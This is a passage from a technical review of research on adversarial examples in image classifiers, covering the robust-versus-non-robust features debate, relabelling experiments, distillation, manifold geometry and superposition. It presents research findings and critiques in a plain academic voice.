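| Original | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original, with adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Robust | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Non-robust | 87.7% | 0.8% |
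| Random | 63.3% | not reported |
| Deterministic | 43.7% | not reported |

Training on the robust set raised accuracy under attack from 4.5% to 48.2% with no change in the training method, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack much further.

The deterministic set gives the strongest evidence against World 1. Guessing would give the correct label 10% of the time. A network that learned from what a person can see in these images would do worse, because it would label ordinary cats as deer and ordinary deer as dogs. The network trained on this set gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unaltered photographs.

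As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the deterministic set with perturbations computed on a robust network. Perturbations of this size rarely change a robust network's prediction, so they should carry little information about the shifted label. The pattern reversed, with the resulting network giving the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%.

The effect also appeared on nine broad classes of larger photographs from the ImageNet collection, where networks trained on the random set scored 87.9% and those trained on the deterministic set scored 64.4%. The networks trained on the CIFAR-10 versions scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test images, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one much-used test set.

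Ilyas and colleagues then trained networks of five designs on the deterministic set to study transfer. The better a design did on clean test images after this training, the more often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of that design. The features account predicts this, but five designs is a small sample, and designs that resemble ResNet-50 in other ways might score higher on both measures.

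### Did robust features leak into the perturbations?

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first. Each wrote new code for the relabelling experiments and reproduced the effect, so the argument was about what the results meant.

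Some comments raised no objections. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer treated non-robust features as one case of a wider problem, in which models rely on superficial correlations, and the reply agreed that researchers should study robustness more broadly. Reiichiro Nakano found that robust networks are better at redrawing one picture in the style of another.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, proposed that the new networks might be learning from faint traces of robust features. The reply by Engstrom and colleagues illustrates this with a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can shift it by 0.1. The feature is robust because a shift of 0.1 cannot change its sign. When labels are random, the feature is at first unrelated to them. The attacker then raises it by 0.1 in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every image labelled "dog", which makes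 it slightly correlated with the labels. A new network can learn this weak correlation and then classify ordinary photographs correctly, because the feature is at full strength in them.

This kind of leakage cannot help a network trained on the deterministic set. Every cat in that set is labelled "dog", and the attacker can only lower the feature from 1 to 0.9. At 0.9, the feature still strongly indicates "cat", so a network that uses it learns to call cats dogs.

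Goh measured the leakage using ten features from a robust linear model, which are simple enough that their robustness can be proved. A linear classifier restricted to these features scored 23.5% on ordinary test images after training on the random set, but 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the deterministic set.

Goh described the first result as at least 23.5 points out of 88. The 88% matches what Ilyas and colleagues reported for the ImageNet classes, but Goh's test used CIFAR-10, where they reported 63.3%. Guessing accounts for 10 points of both the 23.5 and the 63.3, so by this calculation leakage explains 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. This is a minimum, since more complex robust features might leak more.

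A control by Ilyas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They made the random set with a robust network, whose perturbations should contain few non-robust features, and training on it still gave 25.2% accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the deterministic set partly to address this problem. Goh found no leakage in that set and thought it plausible that non-robust features accounted for most of the accuracy of models trained on it. The case against World 1 therefore rests mainly on the deterministic set's 43.7% accuracy, and less on the higher 63.3%.

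### Learning from another model's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) obtained a similar result without any perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it classified about 63% of images correctly, then took the 18,768 training images it got wrong and labelled each with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images scored 49.7% on ordinary test images.

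The training images can even come from a different task. Wallace trained a network to classify MNIST digits, then used it to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the labelled clothing classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

Wallace interpreted all of these results, including those of Ilyas and colleagues, as distillation, in which a new model learns from an older model's outputs and recovers part of what the older model had learned. On this reading, the wrong labels contain information about the model that produced them, and adversarial perturbations are only one way to produce such labels.

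Engstrom and colleagues accepted the term "distillation" but argued that it supports their account. The experiments worked across different network designs, so the new network must have been copying features rather than weights. If an early network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will call a horse on grass a frog. A new network trained on that mistake learns that green goes with frogs, which is often true. Distillation of this kind produces a good classifier only if the copied features are good.

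One of Wallace's examples fits this reply less well. A small network memorised 32 random points with random labels, so there was no real pattern to learn. A second network, trained only on the first one's adversarial examples with their wrong labels, got 23 of the original points right, when guessing would get about 16. It had learned part of the memorised boundary from those examples, which contained no useful feature. However, Wallace tested the second network on the same points that the first had memorised. Ilyas and colleagues used test images that neither of their networks had trained on, so memorised answers would not have helped.

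### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to find adversarial examples that belong to World 1. An ordinary PGD attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane may make the picture bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted to remove such clues. The method uses the network under attack, f, and ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same task from different random starts. Each step lowers the sum

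L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one. A change that misleads every network raises the second term, so the attack favours changes that exploit weaknesses specific to f.

Nakkiran then made a deterministic set with each kind of attack and trained new networks on each set. The middle column shows how often an attack made a freshly trained network give the target answer. The shifted label in the last two columns is the one a network would give if it had learned from the visible content of the training images.

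| Attack | Success on f | Success on a new network | Correct label after training | Shifted label after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled its target almost as reliably as PGD did, but the perturbations barely transferred to other networks and contained nothing that helped a new network recognise ordinary images. Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial examples exploit features that are useful for recognising ordinary images and others do not, and that the method of attack determines which kind a researcher finds.

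Engstrom and colleagues saw Nakkiran's result as support for the features account. The perturbations that did not transfer were also useless for training, as they would expect if shared features cause transfer. They also used the result to argue against Wallace's distillation explanation. The labels on Nakkiran's images match the attacked network's answers, as the labels on the PGD images do, yet training on Nakkiran's images did not recover that network's abilities. Distillation alone therefore does not explain why training worked with the PGD images but not with Nakkiran's.

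In the same reply, Engstrom and colleagues also argued that a small leakage of non-robust features from PGD would not explain why their network predicted the correct label more often than the shifted one (43.7% against 16.2%). But in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version with ordinary PGD, the network predicted the shifted label more often (40.4% against 23.7%). In the ℓ2 version the two were close, although the perturbation budget was five times as large as the one Ilyas and colleagues had used. Networks can clearly learn non-robust features even when visible features contradict them, since 23.7% is well above guessing. Whether they rely more on the non-robust features than on the visible ones seems to depend on the details of the attack and training.

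Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns in the data, called adversarial squares. Each image is black (−1) or white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel. A simple linear classifier gets every image right even if an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.9. Nakkiran gave 10% of the images the wrong label and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training images. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then reversed the network's answer on almost every test image.

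A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. According to Nakkiran, the network first learns the sensible boundary and later has to bend it sharply to fit the wrong labels. Overfitting to label noise can therefore produce adversarial examples without non-robust features. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier had no adversarial examples on a similar black-and-white task, but that task's labels were all correct.

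### How the claim narrowed

The original abstract states that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to the presence of *non-robust features*". After the exchange, Engstrom and colleagues stated their message as "Adversarial vulnerability can arise from flipping features in the data". They added that they did not mean to rule out adversarial examples being bugs, or to say that the dataset alone is responsible, since a dataset may contain a useful but fragile pattern that only some network designs can learn.

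The first statement is about what adversarial examples are, while the second is about one thing that can cause them. The second is much easier to defend, and the relabelling experiments support it well. It also has a practical consequence that still holds despite Nakkiran's examples, which is that removing a network's accidental faults will not make it robust if it relies on fragile features.

Ilyas and colleagues added a footnote citing Nakkiran's examples but kept their title, which still suggests the broader claim. Some later work adopted the narrower claim. *Feature Purification* (2020), a theoretical paper on adversarial training, says adversarial examples can "arguably often" arise from features. "Often" is a claim about what share of adversarial examples arise from features, which none of the 2019 experiments measured.

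### Is the definition of a feature vacuous?

Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous, because every dataset has some. Given any robust feature f, one can define f′ to equal f on every image that can occur naturally and −f on every other image. The two are identical on natural data, so f′ is as useful as f. But an attacker can reverse the sign of f′ by slightly changing a natural image into one that never occurs naturally. f′ therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. The same construction works even for the adversarial squares.

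Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a related flaw using linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values. For a linear feature f with weights a, the usefulness that remains under attack is

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖⁎ / ‖a‖_Σ

The first term is the ordinary usefulness, and the second is the most the attacker can subtract from it. In the second term, ‖a‖⁎ measures how far a perturbation of size 1 can move the weighted sum, and ‖a‖_Σ measures how much that sum varies over natural images.

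Goh broke down the pixels of CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs into linear features, from smooth patterns to fine-grained ones. The less robust features also tended to be less useful, and none seemed to be both useful and non-robust. Goh could construct such features in two ways. Adding up many weak, non-robust features gave one that was useful but still non-robust, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one gave a "contaminated" feature that also counts as useful and non-robust, although only its robust part is useful.

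Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows contaminated features, but argued that their experiment rules them out as an explanation. They reasoned that an attacker would change only the useless part of such a feature. In the deterministic set, the useful part would still match the original class, so a new network would learn to associate it with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images. The networks in the experiment did not fail on those images. Goh agreed that the experiment distinguishes the two cases, and said that finding a definition that does so is an open problem.

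This reply does not rule out f′. A new network that learned f′ from the relabelled images would also classify ordinary images correctly, because f′ equals f on those images. The experiment therefore shows that perturbations carry generalisable information, but not that this information is a separate pattern in the photographs. Other explanations of the result remain possible, such as Shamir and Melamed's dimpled boundaries or the interference between features that Gorton and Lewis emphasise.

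The objection that the theory is vacuous therefore weakens the theory more than the experiments. The finding that networks learn fragile features that work on new images is informative. But under the original definition, the claim that a dataset contains such features is informative only if one also specifies which functions a network can realistically learn.

### Useful for what?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned the word "useful". Ilyas and colleagues had tested features only in supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled images. Li and colleagues argued that a truly useful feature should also help in self-supervised learning, where a network learns about images without labels. They tried three such methods:

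- contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image as a pair
- masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image
- diffusion, which trains it to remove noise from an image

Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust sets from supervised networks, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained a network on each set with each of four methods, including supervised learning. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original images. A feature set's score was its lowest ratio across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

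Part of this gap may come from how the images were made. In the robust set, an image's visible content predicts its label. In the non-robust set, each image looks like its randomly chosen starting image, and only a faint perturbation relates to the label. A method trained without labels is likely to represent the visible content and miss the perturbation.

In a further experiment that avoids this problem, Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from self-supervised networks, starting from random noise so that no other photograph was present. With features from a contrastive network, contrastive learning reached 60.0% accuracy, supervised learning 18.7%, and the other two methods less than 14%. Features from the masked-image and diffusion networks also worked best with the method they came from, but the differences were smaller.

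Adversarial examples followed a similar pattern, transferring well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. This counts against the simplest version of the features account, in which any network trained on the same photographs should find the same fragile patterns. It is compatible with the narrower claim, which allows for some networks not learning them. It also doesn't show that the features are unreal in the original sense, since Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as agreement with a label.

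The methods differed in degree. An attack on the full contrastive training objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When Li and colleagues simplified the objective so that the attack pushed the network's internal representation of an image as far as possible from the original, accuracy fell to 33.2%. A direct attack on a supervised classifier lowered its accuracy to 0.8%.

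### Why perturbations contain information about the classes

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first mathematical explanation of why training on mislabelled adversarial images can work. They studied a network with one hidden layer that separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and assumed that the training images are almost orthogonal, meaning that they have very little in common with each other. An earlier theorem shows that such a network, after long enough training, classifies a new image z by the sign of

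F(z) = Σₙ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩

Here xₙ is a training image, yₙ is its label, λₙ is a positive weight, and ⟨xₙ, z⟩ measures how similar the new image z is to xₙ. In effect, each training image's label counts toward the classification of z in proportion to the image's similarity to z.

The best direction of attack on this network is Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ, a blend of all the training images in which one class counts positively and the other negatively. The blend contains information about both classes, though it may look like noise. When a second network is trained on the perturbed images with random labels, its decision depends on the sum of two parts, one from the images and one from the perturbations. The first part mostly cancels out because the labels are unrelated to the images. The second part is proportional to F(z), because every perturbation points either along the blend or in the opposite direction,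 depending on its label.

With enough training images, the second part is larger for most test images, and the new network gives the same answer as the original. The exceptions are mainly test images that closely resemble a few of the training images, because the random labels of those few then affect the answer.

Kumano and colleagues' main result covers random labels, where Goh had found leakage. With two classes, the counterpart of the deterministic set is made by flipping every label, and for that case they also had to assume that ordinary networks focus on non-robust features. The theory is therefore weakest for the deterministic set, which provides the strongest experimental evidence. It also does not address whether the information in the perturbations is robust or non-robust.

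A second paper by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), dropped the assumption of orthogonal images. Its theorems hold for any data but require a very wide network whose weights hardly change during training. A perturbation is again close to a weighted sum of the training images. The original and new networks agree on an image if it lies far enough from both decision boundaries and two simplified formulas, one for each network, have the same sign. Experiments are needed to find out how many real photographs meet these conditions.

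Both papers prove that the new network imitates the original one, whether or not the original is accurate. This imitation is what Wallace meant by distillation. The conclusion of Ilyas and colleagues also requires that the original network had learned something true about the classes, and its accuracy on unseen images shows that it had.

### Measuring the share of each kind

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeats the relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10 and reproduces both of the 2019 findings. Training on the random set gave 62.0% accuracy on clean images, and training on the deterministic set gave 33.4%. When the perturbations were made by Nakkiran's method, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

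The researchers then estimated how many adversarial examples are of each kind. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and scored how much the copies' average output changed between each original image and its adversarial version. A score of 1 means the output changed as much as it does between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the output hardly changed, which marks the example as an accident of the attacked network. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks that scored below 0.05.

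| Largest change per pixel (ℓ∞) | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

When networks were trained the ordinary way, about half of the successful attacks with the smallest budget exploited accidents, but almost none did at 8/255, the budget Nakkiran had used. The word "often" is therefore accurate for PGD with larger budgets. The exact shares depend on the cut-off. At 1/255, 23.1% of examples scored below 0.01 and 64.3% scored below 0.10. The score also counts anything the copies share as a feature of the data, although networks with the same design and training could share a fault.

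Sharpness-aware minimization, the method in the last column, searches for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It greatly reduced the share of accidents, but the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. A change in training that affects only one of the two weaknesses is better evidence that they are distinct than the scores alone.

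The same researchers also trained a network on their own version of the robust set. Against attacks with a budget of 8/255, it classified only 2.0% of images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues had also found the robust set less protective than it first appeared, and took this as a sign that data are not the only source of vulnerability. If accidents of the model had caused the vulnerability of the network with 2.0% accuracy, most of the successful attacks on it should have had scores near 0, but only 6.4% scored below 0.05.

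The researchers suspected that the network had learned non-robust features from supposedly robust images. To test this, they used the network to build another training set by the original procedure. If its features had been robust, the new images should have resembled the classes they were labelled with. But they still looked like their starting images, as the images in the non-robust set did. The procedure had therefore not isolated robust features, so the robust set is weaker evidence about the role of data than it seemed in 2019. The relabelled sets do not depend on that procedure.

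## Measuring where adversarial examples lie relative to natural data

Training on mislabelled images showed that adversarial perturbations can contain information about the classes, but it did not show where the perturbed images lie. According to the off-manifold accounts, they lie outside the data manifold, the region of natural images. Testing this requires a way to tell whether an image is on the manifold. Nobody has an exact description of the manifold for natural photographs, so researchers use a model of it, and their results depend partly on that model.

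### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin worked out their account for linear classifiers, where the geometry is simple enough to calculate. They compared each classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose average is closer. Its boundary crosses the line between the two averages at the midpoint, at a right angle. Let b be a vector of length 1 pointing from one average to the other, and let c be a vector of length 1 at right angles to another classifier's boundary. The deviation angle δ is the angle between them:

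cos δ = b · c

If the second boundary also passes through the midpoint, and the averages are a distance L apart, each average lies (L/2) · cos δ from that boundary. When δ is 0 degrees, an attacker has to move an average image halfway to the other class's average. As δ approaches 90 degrees, this distance shrinks towards zero.

A boundary can tilt that far without misclassifying many images. It is like an upright board that passes through a tabletop, with red dots on one side and blue dots on the other. If the board tilts until it is almost flat, it still meets the table along the same line, so every dot stays on its own side. But the board is now just above or below dots that used to be far from it.

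Real data are never perfectly flat, so Tanay and Griffin calculated a case with normally distributed points whose variance is 1 along the table and one millionth in height. Tilting the board from 9 to 81 degrees away from upright changes the label of only 0.2% of the points but brings a typical point about six times closer to the board.

Overfitting can produce such tilts. Tanay and Griffin returned to their black and white half-images, on which a linear classifier had no adversarial examples, and replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A support vector machine that tolerated some training errors had a deviation angle of about 3 degrees. One that had to fit every training image had an angle of 87 degrees, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations fooled it. On the handwritten 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty against overfitting raised the angle from 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest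 at intermediate penalties. With the weakest penalties, the boundary tilted mainly along directions in which the digits varied little.

Tanay and Griffin suggested that overfitting also causes the adversarial examples of deep networks, through a nonlinear version of tilting, but they tested only linear classifiers. Even in linear classifiers, a large tilt did not always mean overfitting. When they rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, the classifier's test error fell slightly, to 1.2%, even though its deviation angle was about 86 degrees.

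In the made-up example of cats and dogs used to illustrate the features account, the most accurate classifier relied mainly on measurement B, which varied little among the cats or among the dogs, and its deviation angle is about 84 degrees. A boundary can therefore lie close to the data either because training overfitted or because a low-variance direction is informative. For many adversarial examples, the relabelling experiments support the second reason more strongly, since new networks would not have learned to recognise ordinary photographs from them if the boundary's tilt had only fitted noise.

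### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and Melamed offer a reason why training would bring a deep network's decision boundary close to the data. In their illustration, the images form a flat sheet halfway up a box, with clusters of red and blue training points arranged like a chessboard. When they trained a small network on this task, its boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, instead of forming the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect.

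In the first phase of training, which they call clinging, the boundary moves towards the sheet. Points on the wrong side of the boundary pull it down where it starts above the sheet and up where it starts below. The dimples that form next can be shallow if the network's confidence changes steeply at right angles to the sheet. Shallow dimples make training easier but leave every image close to the boundary.

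The model predicts that the boundary will approach the images early in training and that perturbations will point away from the manifold, which is why they look like noise rather than the target class. It also predicts that adversarial training will deepen the dimples. Attacks on a robust network would then have to move partly along the manifold, so their perturbations would look more like the target class, as other researchers had already observed.

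Shamir and Melamed checked the first prediction by training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small before training, which the clinging phase cannot explain.

The model also gives a geometric interpretation of the relabelling experiments. Suppose a network separates cats from guacamole with a boundary that passes ε below each cat picture and ε above each guacamole picture. The attacker lowers each cat by 2ε and raises each guacamole by 2ε, so both cross the boundary. A new network has to label the lowered cats "guacamole" and the raised guacamole "cat". It can do so with the same boundary as the first network, which lies ε above the lowered cats and ε below the raised guacamole. With that boundary, it also labels ordinary cats "cat".

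Shamir and Melamed consider this compatible with the features account and associate non-robust features with the off-manifold dimensions. But their explanation does not cover Nakkiran's perturbations, which also moved images across the first network's boundary, yet training on them did not recreate that boundary. Their model would need to explain why networks share some off-manifold directions and not others. Shamir and Melamed call transfer between networks their main open problem.

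### Comparing steps on and off the manifold

To test the prediction about direction, Shamir and Melamed approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Changing each number slightly gives k directions in which the rebuilt image can vary. They treated these as the directions along the manifold and directions at right angles to them as off-manifold. They then ran PGD three times, once unrestricted, once only along the manifold and once only off it.

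The table gives the average ℓ2 change needed to fool the network, as a multiple of the change an unrestricted attack needs. The chance column gives the multiple expected if the network's gradient pointed in a random direction relative to the manifold. For an image with n pixel values, restricting the attack to k directions would then lengthen the step by a factor of about √(n/k).

| Images | n | k | Along the manifold | Along the manifold, by chance | Off the manifold |
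|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 (planes and cars) | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet (goldfish and sharks) | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 1.02 |

Attacks confined to the manifold needed much larger changes than unrestricted attacks, as the off-manifold accounts predict, while off-manifold attacks needed hardly larger ones. But the chance column shows that most of this difference would appear even in a network that treated all directions alike. Attacking along the manifold was harder than chance would suggest only on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it was much easier.

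The measurements therefore fit Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's simpler argument that perturbations leave the manifold because nearly all directions lead off it. They give little support to the more specific claim that training makes networks especially sensitive off the manifold.

The autoencoder also approximated the image manifold only coarsely. On CIFAR-10, its reconstructions differed from the original images by an average ℓ2 distance of 7.88, while a change of about 0.3 was enough to fool the network. The modelled manifold was therefore about 26 times further from a typical photograph than the adversarial example was. Shamir and Melamed used only the modelled manifold's directions, not its position, but those directions may differ at the photograph itself.

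### Adversarial examples on the manifold

If adversarial examples existed only off the manifold, attacks that stayed on it would fail. Gilmer and colleagues had found errors on their two spheres, but the main evidence from images comes from a 2019 paper by David Stutz and colleagues.

For each class, they trained a generative model that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image of that class. To make an on-manifold adversarial example, they started from the code of a real image and searched nearby codes for one that produced an image the classifier got wrong. Because the generator for, say, the letter A should produce only As, the new image should keep its true label. They ran experiments on handwritten characters, clothing and faces, and on synthetic images they generated themselves so that the manifold was known.

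On-manifold adversarial examples existed in all of these settings, and training on them improved accuracy on ordinary test images. Stutz and colleagues concluded that these examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake a classifier makes on a new image. But they also found that ordinary adversarial examples, which are not restricted to the manifold, leave it. Shamir and Melamed later cited this work as showing that adversarial examples are off-manifold, while Salvatore and colleagues cited it as proof that off-manifold accounts cannot be the full explanation. The two readings are compatible because adversarial examples usually leave the manifold but do not have to.

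The strength of this evidence for real photographs depends on the generator. If it produces blurred or unnatural images, some of the errors counted as on-manifold are actually off the manifold. If it misses some natural variation, a realistic image may be counted as off-manifold. A small change to a latent code can also change many pixels a lot, so an on-manifold example may be a plainly different picture of the letter A, which would not count as adversarial under a small pixel budget. The synthetic images avoid the first two problems, but not the third.

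The number of dimensions in the manifold is uncertain. For a single class of CIFAR-10, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, obtained 98, 260 or 4.5 dimensions with three different measures. Shamir and Melamed allowed 128 for two classes. With 20 dimensions instead, the chance figure for CIFAR-10 in the table would rise from 4.9 to about 12.4, and the measured 6.2 would suggest that the network was unusually sensitive along the manifold. But the measured value would change too, so only a new experiment could show which conclusion holds.

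### The images a network accepts as one class

Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class, which they call its perceptual manifold, instead of modelling the manifold around each image. To sample this set, they started with an image of random noise and changed it in small steps to raise the network's confidence in the class, stopping when the confidence passed 90%.

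They estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λᵢ of the samples along their principal directions:

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more similar as the dimension rises. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so it gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

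| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The often-quoted contrast between 3,060 and 20 mixes the two measures, but the gap is very large on either one. The gap also appeared in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The set of images that CLIP matched to a string of gibberish had about as many dimensions as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom", so the high dimension does not reflect anything about bedrooms.

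### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues used a simplified model to connect dimension with vulnerability. They replaced the set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in a space of D dimensions, and estimated its squared distance from a random image:

E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The first term comes from the dimensions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The second is the distance from the image to the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining dimensions, where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. Radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, as in their simulation, give an R of about 19.3. Then:

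- d = 20: 3,052/6 + 0 ≈ 509, a distance of about 22.6
- d = 3,060: 12/6 + (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 13, a distance of about 3.6

A 20-dimensional set is about as far away as another random image, at 22.6, while the 3,060-dimensional set is much closer. Salvatore and colleagues give a squared distance of about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid. The formula gives a smaller figure because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. Both distances are at least ten times the 0.3 change that fooled Shamir and Melamed's CIFAR-10 network. The model explains why a set with more dimensions is closer, but not why adversarial examples are so close.

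### Eighteen networks

If high dimension causes vulnerability, more robust networks should accept sets of inputs with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Robust accuracy here means the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, as predicted. The sets with fewer dimensions were also further from random noise, and a check starting from natural images gave similar distances. In the most robust networks, samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional sets were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, while most other samples looked like noise.

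A very robust network that accepted a nearly full-dimensional set would have counted strongly against the claim that robustness requires low dimension, but none of the 18 networks did this. The relationship between robustness and dimension was loose, however. One network accepted a set of "frogs" with a participation ratio of 3,016 and still had a robust accuracy of 43%. If high dimension were enough to put a class within reach of every image, an attacker could have turned nearly any picture into a frog, and robust accuracy would have been close to zero.

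The correlation also doesn't show that a lower dimension causes robustness. Nearly all the robust networks came from some form of adversarial training, which might lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. Or robustness might lower the dimension. A network that changes its answers only when an image changes a lot will accept fewer of the images around each natural one, which may shrink its sets.

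The way Salvatore and colleagues drew their samples complicates this. An ordinary network needs only a slight change before it accepts a noise image, so its samples are still mostly noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 they measured. For a robust network, the search has to change the noise much more, which leaves the samples less varied. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how much each search changed the noise, so some of its correlation with distance from noise is built into the method.

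The participation ratio also measures spread, not volume. A one-dimensional curve wound evenly through the whole space would score close to 3,072. The nearest-neighbour estimate does not have this problem, but it was only a lower bound.

The sampling procedure also varied slightly between networks. Robust networks more often needed added noise or momentum for the search to succeed, and the search failed for one class in each of two networks. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks whose defences obscure their gradients, because sampling them would have taken too much computation.

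### An earlier measurement with the opposite trend

Fort and Ganguli, who both worked on the 2026 study, had already measured such sets in another way with colleagues. They took a random flat slice through image space, passing through a training image of a different class, and searched it for an image that the network assigned to the target class. Two flat spaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space around them. So if slices of dimension d are just large enough to meet the set reliably, the set has about 3,072 − d dimensions. For a well-trained network on CIFAR-10, this gave more than 3,000 dimensions. The two methods start from different points, so their agreement makes it unlikely that the high dimension results only from starting from noise.

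Instead, networks with higher-dimensional sets tended to be more accurate and more robust to random noise and 15 kinds of image corruption. Wider networks and larger training sets raised the dimension, while training on random labels lowered it. The one exception was averaging several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Fort and colleagues did not test their networks on adversarial examples, although they cite evidence that resistance to random noise predicts resistance to adversarial examples. They also compared ordinarily trained networks, whose dimensions may have varied for different reasons than those of adversarially trained ones. But the conflicting trends show that lower dimension does not accompany every kind of robustness. The 2026 paper does not discuss the earlier result.

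None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension. An experimenter could add a penalty on dimension to otherwise ordinary training and then attack the network. If high dimension causes the vulnerability, the network should be more robust even though it never trained on adversarial examples.

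## Controlling superposition in small networks and looking for its traces in larger ones

Salvatore and colleagues compared networks that other people had trained, so they could not show whether lowering the dimension of a class makes a network robust. In small networks, researchers who study superposition can control how many features share each dimension and then attack the network. In full-size networks, they have mostly had to look for indirect signs of superposition.

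### How small overlaps add up

In superposition, the readout of feature j is its own activation plus interference from the other features. This interference is the sum of their activations aᵢ, each weighted by the dot product vⱼ · vᵢ of the two features' directions. The dot product is zero when two directions are at right angles, but the directions cannot all be at right angles when there are more features than dimensions, so some features can interfere with each other.

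Suppose 400 other features overlap with feature j, each with a dot product of +0.05 or −0.05. On an ordinary image, perhaps five are fully active (aᵢ = 1), so the interference is at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The network can filter that out by ignoring readouts below 0.3. An attacker changes all 400 activations by 0.05, raising those with positive dot products and lowering the rest. The interference is now 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, and the network treats an absent feature as fully active. The linear explanation relies on the same kind of sum, with weights in place of dot products.

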